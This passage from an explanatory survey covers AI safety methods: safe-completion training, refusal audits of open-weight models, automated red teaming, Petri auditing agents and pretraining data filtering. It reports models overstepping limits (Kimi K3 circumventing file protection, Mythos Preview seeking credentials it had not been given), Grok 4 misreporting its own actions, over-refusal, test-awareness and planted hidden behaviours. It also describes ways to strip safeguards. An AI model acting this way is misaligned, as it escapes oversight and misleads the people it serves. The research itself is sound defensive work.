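A safe completion is as helpful as the safety policy allows. Yuan and colleagues kept the early stages of deliberative alignment but gave the model three options: answer fully, give general guidance without usable detail, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is the product:

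r = h × s

Some invented scores show what this encourages.

| Reply to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance with a few details too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a reply with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. If they were added, full instructions would score 1.0 and a flat refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal. A reply can also score points for helpfulness by giving a clear explanation or a useful alternative, even if it doesn't do what the user asked. "I can't answer that", which worked well for Anthropic's early chatbot, now scores close to zero.

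OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match this approach. The old rule covered requests for advice or instructions, and the new one covers replies that would make harm materially easier. Under the new rule, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses when the user's harmful intent is obvious, such as when someone says they want to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

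### How well safe completions worked

The fairest test compared two models that were built the same way as OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The team took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collected four replies to each prompt from each model, and had a reasoning model grade them. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests about illegal activity, although the team thinks these extra failures were mostly minor.

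The model's safe replies were also more helpful. The largest gain, more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. But a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so the model could gain a point or two by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals. Training had also rewarded it for doing this.

The team then asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

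| Comparison | Replies judged safe | More helpful reply (the rest were ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: refusal training / safe completions | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| Released models: o3 / GPT-5 | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3, so the matched pair is better evidence of the method's effect. It suggests that the method improved helpfulness clearly and safety slightly.

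The failures seem to have become less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The matched models were equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful. A language model graded these replies too, and its judgment of whether a biological procedure would help an attacker is less convincing than that of a panel of specialists.

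According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster version of GPT-5 handled requests about illegal activity better than GPT-4o did. OpenAI credits this improvement to safe completions. The model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech, one of the problems toxicity-era researchers had worked on most.

Yuan and colleagues cite both of Anthropic's 2022 papers on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but none of Facebook's work on dialogue safety. Those papers indirectly connect Facebook's evasive replies to OpenAI's attempt to replace refusals, but the reward formula has no documented link to baked-in safety.

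### One question, three kinds of reply

The fireworks question shows how much the user's experience has changed. BlenderBot's classifier screened for offensive language and would probably have let the question through, so the top row is based on a hypothetical version trained to recognise explosives.

| Kind of reply | What the user gets | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Canned response (2020) | An invitation to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding | They get no help and may not realise that they set off a filter. |
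| Refusal training (o3) | Complete figures or "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", depending on the wording | They get everything or nothing, and may have to guess which wording works. |
| Safe completion (GPT-5) | No figures, but the relevant safety standards, advice to use certified equipment and the manufacturer's data, and an offer to draft a checklist | They know why the figures are missing and where to get them. |

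An honest user who phrased the question technically was better off with o3, which answered it. GPT-5 refuses and adds useful advice, and it concludes in its reasoning that it must "refuse politely". This is safer because somebody building a bomb no longer gets the figures by phrasing the question technically. However, Yuan and colleagues give GPT-5's reply only to the technical wording, so the example doesn't show that it treats both versions alike.

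Sending the question to a weaker fallback model would do little to reduce the danger, because answering it takes ordinary electrical knowledge that the weaker model probably has too.

### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without an outside classifier, so training is the only safeguard that comes with it. How good that safeguard is depends heavily on the developer. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, and these five show the range on OR-Bench.

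| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two kinds of error was almost zero (−0.03), though with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Still, a model can refuse constantly and be unsafe, as Airavata does, or do well on both measures, as Qwen does. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, and they suggest that a developer's training choices matter more than model size.

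The audit is a limited guide to today's open-weight models. Most of the models it tested are small, and the newest date from around the start of 2025. The two language models that judged the replies agreed well on refusals but much less on harmfulness, so the 29.71% for DeepSeek is less certain than it looks. The tests also measure offensive and generally harmful replies, not whether a model can give useful help with a weapon.

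Someone who has a model's parameters can undo even good safety training. They can write the opening words of a reply themselves, which is enough to defeat a shallow refusal, or they can fine-tune the model further. Facebook's small chatbot lost most of its baked-in safety after being fine-tuned only on polite conversation. Baked-in safety therefore only partly solved the problem it was meant for, because it stops people from removing the safeguard by deleting a file but not from removing it through further training.

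Honest operators can add a classifier, such as Llama Guard or HaloGuard. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the more permissive models need this kind of moderation. Moderation protects the operator's users, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will leave the classifier out.

### Why companies use both

A company that runs its own model can put classifiers around it that users can't remove. A diagram in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows the model's training as one layer of GPT-5's safeguards, alongside checks on inputs and filters on outputs. As a precaution, OpenAI turned on its additional safeguards for biology and chemistry when it released GPT-5's reasoning model.

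Training alone does not block enough attacks. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on that model, the model avoided an unsafe reply in 99.5% of cases involving non-violent crime. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one unsafe reply. Classifiers outside the model greatly reduce such risks, as Anthropic found when it replayed attacks from its first bug bounty.

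Classifiers are also easier to update. Anthropic answered the Amazon researchers' technique with a new classifier within weeks, without training a new Fable. But a classifier can only let a reply through, stop it or send the request elsewhere. Only the model's own training can produce an answer about fireworks that keeps the safety advice and omits the wiring figures. A model that usually leaves out the dangerous part also gives the classifier fewer answers to block, so honest users are interrupted less often.

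The two layers can still fail together, because a disguise that gets a request past the model's training may also hide the answer from the classifier.

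## Language models as automatic attackers

Developers want to find shared weaknesses like this before they release a model, but people can only write attacks so fast, and BAD has fewer than 6,000 conversations. At the AI company DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write 500,000 questions for another, an experiment they describe in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

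1. An attacking model, in this case also Gopher, writes a question, x.
2. The target writes a reply, y.
3. A classifier, r(x, y), estimates the probability that the reply is offensive, given the question. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

Perez and colleagues reused BAD directly in several ways. They trained the classifier on BAD's labelled messages. For whole conversations, they showed the attacker examples from the 85 BAD dialogues in which the bot had been offensive at least seven times. They also turned 20 offensive questions from BAD into templates for testing how the chatbot talked about different groups of people.

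The classifier also learned a quirk of the dataset. In BAD, the human attacker always speaks first, so attackers' messages fall on odd-numbered turns, and the classifier became more likely to flag messages on those turns. When the team used it to check the attacking model's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as chatbot replies. Putting "Hello" before each question moved it to an even-numbered turn and cut the number of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5.

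Perez and colleagues preferred their classifier to Facebook's because it had a higher F1 on BAD, 87.5 compared with 80.8, but that advantage is doubtful. Their classifier's accuracy was slightly lower, 84.5% compared with 85.1%. If about 40% of the test messages were offensive, as in BAD as a whole, a classifier with 84.5% accuracy couldn't reach an F1 above 84 for detecting offensive messages. The two teams may have calculated F1 for different labels.

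### Harder questions, less variety

The simplest attacker continued a text that began "List of questions to ask someone". Of its 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The team used these cases to make the attacker more effective in three ways.

One was to put five earlier questions into the attacker's instructions as examples. They picked each with a probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), so a question whose reply had scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply had scored 0.1. Another was to fine-tune the attacker on the questions that had worked. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned attacker with reinforcement learning, using the reward

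reward = −log(1 − r)

A reply that scores 0.5 gives the attacker a reward of about 0.7, and one that scores 0.99 gives 4.6. An attacker trained only on this reward could learn to repeat a single question that works. The team therefore added a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned attacker's choice of words, weighting the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α.

| Who wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Three-word sequences that were distinct |
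|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, simple instructions | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Gopher, shown earlier successes | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People (opening questions in BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

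Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate of offensive replies, but 78% of the attacker's questions now contained the word "invisible". The chatbot responded badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had pushed the attacker towards that question. The 42.3% figure therefore mostly measures one weakness. Fixing that weakness would sharply lower the figure but leave most of the chatbot's other problems in place. The simple attacker is more useful for finding how many different problems the chatbot has, and the trained one for estimating how badly a persistent user could make it behave.

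Another reason to be careful with the 42.3% is that the same classifier rewarded the attacker during training and counted its successes afterwards. The attacker may partly have learned to draw out replies that the classifier wrongly labeled offensive.

The human attackers of BAD succeeded about as often as the α = 0.4 attacker. More than a third of their opening questions were themselves offensive, while the simple attacker mostly succeeded with innocent ones. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases that most often made the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in BAD. They concluded that human and automatic red teaming find different failures and that developers should use both.

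### Offensive replies breed more

The team then ran 4,000 conversations of up to 16 turns between the chatbot and each version of the attacker. When the chatbot was under attack, its replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies it had given in a row, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive, even when the attacker had been instructed to have a normal, friendly chat.

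After a run of insults, another insult is more likely. But conversations that turn nasty early may simply be about nastier subjects, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Perez and colleagues recommend ending offensive conversations as early as possible, which is sensible under either explanation.

### Changing what counts as a failure

The method can also use an r that detects something other than rudeness. To look for leaks of training data, Perez and colleagues replaced the classifier with a program that checked whether a reply repeated 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data. It found 1,709 such replies to the original half a million questions. In 821 of them, the passage occurred only once in the training data, so a text doesn't have to be common for a model to repeat it.

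The researchers also had the attacker ask the chatbot for phone numbers, and used a search pattern to find them in the replies. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Some of the numbers belonged to real helplines, and the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

A program that compares 13 words rarely makes a mistake, unlike a classifier that estimates offensiveness. How much developers can trust an automatic attack therefore depends a good deal on how easy the harm is to check.

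Ethan Perez and a different group of colleagues extended the idea in late 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write test questions about a chosen behaviour, such as flattering the user or seeking power, along with the answer that would reveal it. Scoring is easy because r is 1 if the target picks that answer and 0 if it doesn't. An insult detector would have passed nearly all of these answers, since a model can flatter someone or ask for more power politely. However, a model's answers to test questions may differ from what it does when it has a task to finish.

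Sycophancy, or flattery, also turned out to be more than one behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model gave some weight to a wrong claim in the question, even before any training as an assistant. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that early stage but present in every model with later training. A single written question can only reveal whether a model is swayed by a wrong claim, because testing whether it gives in to an objection takes at least two turns.

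### Agents that run whole scenarios

Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction, and an auditor model then tests the target model in that situation. The auditor invents a company with its documents and software tools, plays the user, makes up what the tools return, and responds to whatever the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the whole transcript for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and other behaviours, and passes the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers.

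Petri has the same attacker, target and scorer as the 2022 DeepMind work, but x is now an entire simulated workplace and y is everything the target does in it. The BAD data is no longer used. It is less certain whether Petri's design came from the DeepMind work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) list both in *AuditBench* as ways of using models to audit models, and several of them helped build Petri. They clearly knew the earlier paper, but listing it as related work doesn't establish that Petri was based on it.

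In its first test, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models given wide powers inside a fictional company tried to report its wrongdoing to outsiders, and a few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. An offensiveness classifier isn't designed to detect this kind of behavior.

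Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which followed in January, describes 181 seed instructions. Two auditors ran each one, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. When researchers read the transcripts behind one high score, they found that xAI's model Grok 4 would do things nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their size depends on how many of the scenarios invite a given behaviour. The company uses a similar audit to compare its own releases, and reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools, and says it did this so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

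### Targets that notice the test

BlenderBot was presumably no more polite in tests than in ordinary use, but newer models often recognise artificial scenarios and may behave better in them.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions to be more believable and added a classifier that sends the auditor's less plausible messages back for rewriting. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models remarked that they might be in a test by a median of 47.3%. The changes also led the auditor to hide its temptations later in the conversation, among mundane material, where some targets overlooked them. As a result, several models took less unprompted initiative, but this does not mean they had become more cautious.

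Researchers measure how realistic an audit is by showing a judge model the audit and a real conversation and asking which is real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. In a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the judge picked the audit in only 4.6% of comparisons when the auditor invented everything, and in 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. These audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to make a task appear complete, and the extra realism didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also used Petri to build a more realistic test that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

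A newer approach starts from recordings of real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took recordings of people programming with an AI agent, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor continue it. The continued sessions won 42% of comparisons with other real sessions, while the untouched originals won 43% and scenarios that Petri invented from scratch won 29%. No model said it was being tested in any of the 900 audits, though in five the model seemed unsure.

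The audits tested for overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In one scenario, the agent found that it wasn't allowed to change a file it needed. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, kept getting round the protection even after Lim and Neo added a written rule against doing so, while the other two models stopped completely. Kimi's developer had reported similar behaviour, so this is probably a real trait of the model.

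A model can recognise a test without saying so, and neither the judge's comparisons nor a search for remarks about being tested would catch this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has been modest so far.

### Too rare for the audit

Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent in early 2026, a team spent 24 hours testing it, partly with an automated audit. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when the company monitored real internal use. The model sometimes tried to get round restrictions to finish a task, for instance by searching for login credentials it hadn't been given.

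Anthropic gives several reasons why testing missed these behaviours. An auditor struggles to fake the very long sessions in which they occur, the testers saw less variety than real users provide, and a 24-hour limit encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures. The behaviours were also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000.

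The company's full audit has 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios. If a behaviour turned up in one session in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

1 − 0.9999²³⁰⁰ ≈ 21%

An auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so its real chances of finding it may be much better, but only if somebody has thought of the right scenario. One of Lim and Neo's scenarios left a colleague's credentials within the agent's reach. Depending on the model, the agent used them in 1% to 6% of audits. These were different models from Mythos Preview, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a rare behaviour becomes much easier to study once developers know what to look for. Developers can learn that by monitoring real use, but only after the model has been deployed.

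### A search limited by its judge

Even if the auditor creates the right situation and the target misbehaves, the failure goes unrecorded if the judge doesn't detect it. Perez and colleagues raised this problem themselves, noting that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the attacker gets no reward for failures the judge doesn't detect and so learns to stop producing them.

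Petri's judge is much broader than a hate speech classifier, and people read the transcripts it flags, so they can throw out false alarms and notice patterns, as they did with Grok 4. But they have no reason to open a transcript that the judge has scored as harmless, so they won't catch what it missed. Perez and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold for flagging, which gives people more to read. Developers could also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts. If 1% of these contained something serious, a person who read 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one case, assuming they recognised it.

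Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's odd decisions, but it can't recover something they all miss. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, averaged three models' scores of Petri transcripts and found only moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75.

Slater and colleagues also found that an audit's result depends heavily on what the auditor is given to read. With one pair of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could see how the target had behaved on a related test. Such increases mostly remained when the auditor saw only a short summary of the test, without the target's answers. With another pair, access to an unrelated piece of software lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The target model stayed the same in each comparison,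 so a low score may only mean that the auditor didn't know what to try.

Models can also refuse to act as auditors or judges, so safeguards against misuse can interfere with testing for it. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because it declined so often, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from running some of the audits for harmful compliance. *ANCHOR* (2026), which has auditors play malicious users, argues that refusals like these make estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic.

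### Models with planted flaws

The best way to find out what an audit misses is to test it on a model whose faults are already known. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models for this purpose. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. Some were trained on example conversations and others on fictional documents describing the behaviour. The team then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

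An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model for each tool and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
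| Conversation and a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Even with ten guesses and the best tool, the investigator failed in 42% of runs. It did far worse on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, where its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

Petri's summaries helped the investigator identify some flaws. It identified models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. It relied on the summaries and asked roughly a third as many questions of its own, often following up themes from Petri that were unrelated to the planted flaw, such as self-preservation. The team had used Petri's first version with its standard scenarios,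 many of them about sabotage, so a researcher who wrote scenarios for these particular flaws would probably get better results.

The judge's limits appeared unexpectedly with one model that became steadily more excitable as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this quite accurately. The investigator read them but wrongly concluded that the model was sycophantic, fitting the evidence to a fault it already had a name for.

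These tests may still overstate the auditors' ability. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Researchers can also plant only flaws they can describe, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that auditors could find misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

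## Removing harmful text from the training data

Besides auditing a model for faults it has already learned, developers can also try to prevent those faults by deleting unwanted text before training. DialoGPT's developers did this with a blocklist in 2019, but a good deal of offensive content survived. A year later, Xu and colleagues tried filtering with a safety classifier.

### Two filters for Reddit conversations

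They compared two ways of cleaning their Reddit data. One dropped a reply if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it, which kept 70% of the data. The other dropped all posts by any user with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which kept only 30%. That limit was strict, because a similar classifier flagged 16.5% of Reddit replies overall.

Xu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on each version of the data. A classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the chatbot trained on everything, 5.8% after filtering individual replies, and 11.1% after filtering by author. The author filter removed far more text but reduced flagged replies less. They suggest this is because many people who are usually civil sometimes write something offensive, and the author filter kept all their posts. Neither filter made the chatbot worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

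After the team fine-tuned both chatbots on polite conversations, the difference between the filters nearly disappeared (6.4% for the author filter, 6.8% for the other). The team didn't report results for an unfiltered chatbot of the same size with the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the filtering still contributed.

Xu and colleagues doubted that filtering could be enough, because a chatbot trained without examples of abuse won't have learned how to respond to it, so they turned to baked-in safety. They cite a study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had already reported that further training on clean text made models less toxic when they generated text without a prompt, but that they still produced toxic text in response to some prompts.

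### What clean data cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind filtered a large collection of web pages by Perspective score in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version of the collection, then had each model continue 100,000 prompts, 25 times per prompt. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored as toxic.

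| Pages removed | Pages kept | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But the model trained with the strictest filter predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The strictest filter also reduced accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

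Researchers measure this kind of damage with the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. On the least toxic pages, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17, so the model typically gave the right word about 16% less probability. On the most toxic pages, it raised the loss by 0.9, which means about 59% less probability. The filter therefore weakened the model most on toxic text, as the team intended, but it also made the model worse at harmless text.

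The loss on harmless text rose unevenly. It rose more for text about actresses than about male actors, more for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English that white Americans typically use. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the pages to begin with, and Perspective was more likely to score it as toxic. Perspective's bias also distorted the evaluation. Of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective scored as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless.

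Xu, Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Washington found a similar pattern with methods applied after the original training, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They fine-tuned a model on non-toxic comments, steered its choice of words in two ways, or generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With the other steering method at full strength, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times as high as on white-aligned English, compared with about three times as high without any detoxification.

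The Berkeley team traces this to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities because it targets them. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of abuse. Speakers of the dialect may then have to write differently to get a sensible answer. As an example of a chatbot avoiding a topic, the team cites Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

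### Filtering for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to dangerous knowledge. They came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models that people couldn't remove with a little fine-tuning. Their filter is an adaptation of the older method, because they cite Welbl and colleagues on the damage and cultural bias that filtering can cause, and they changed the target from offensive language to biology that could help someone make a weapon.

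Their pipeline has two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 papers on risky biology. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. It passed more than 90% of documents, which contained fewer than two of them, without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that it judged to be about risky biology rather than biology in general.

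The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and deleted everything the word search caught, about 8% to 9% of documents.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge and are fairly harmless themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice version, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The team found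 no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

In the more important test, the team fine-tuned the models on the risky papers, as an attacker might. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, whereas the filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models.

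Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle, since the attack took 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge an attacker who could do this could easily run it for longer. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised a model's score instead of lowering it. They suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

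### Three points out of a hundred

Anthropic published its own experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier, built like those in Constitutional Classifiers, to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They report that this cut harmful capability by 33% with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities.

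Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. That drop of 2.9 points is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over chance, or about three fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The unfiltered model knew so little that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a strong one. The team left for later work the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

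They also found that a classifier that scores higher on test documents can be worse at filtering training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, had an F1 of 96 on their test documents, against 94 for the small classifier. But when they used it as a second check on what the small classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on the unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think the test documents, which language models had written, may have differed too much from real web pages.

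Outsiders can't tell how much of this work reaches released models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, with filters for individual harms still to come.

### Removing words instead of documents

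A model can learn from a few dangerous sentences in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore used a classifier to label each token. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities to remove.

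In one study, researchers replaced medical tokens in the training data with a placeholder and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with 1/30 when they deleted whole documents instead. Filtering also worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are much larger than these.

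The filtered models became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but no worse at less related subjects. This is a milder version of what happened with minority dialects, where filters removed harmless text because the classifier rated it as similar to the target text.

The same methods can remove other kinds of text. *Position* (2026), a paper about how governments could misuse alignment techniques for censorship, points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event and a classifier can remove a viewpoint. Any model later trained on the filtered data will also lack that material, and its developers may not know.

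### The case for keeping toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making each trained model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

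| What the team did after the main training | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned it on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Trained it on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered it weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered it strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but less toxic after each detoxification method. The result for weak steering is the most convincing, because weak steering hardly affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score but damaged that ability much more. Once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered model more toxic again.

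Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in its activations, and a model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They define

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a line with another. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, a push against toxicity also moves the harmless concept by 80% as much. In a very small artificial model, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and the overlap shrank as the team added examples. They didn't measure this directly in the language models, but linear probes could detect toxicity slightly more accurately in the one that had read 4chan.

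In 2021, Welbl and colleagues found that the F1 of a toxicity classifier that read their model's activations fell from 78 to 73 when the model had been trained only on strictly filtered pages.

Li and colleagues' approach works only if someone applies steering after training. A person who downloads the model can leave out the steering, and will then have a more toxic model than one trained on clean data. The gain in resistance to jailbreaks is also uncertain. With strong steering, automated attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic text, a difference that could be due to chance.

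### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of fiction and research in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it might learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline. For one model, they deleted documents about AI. For two others, they kept everything and added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

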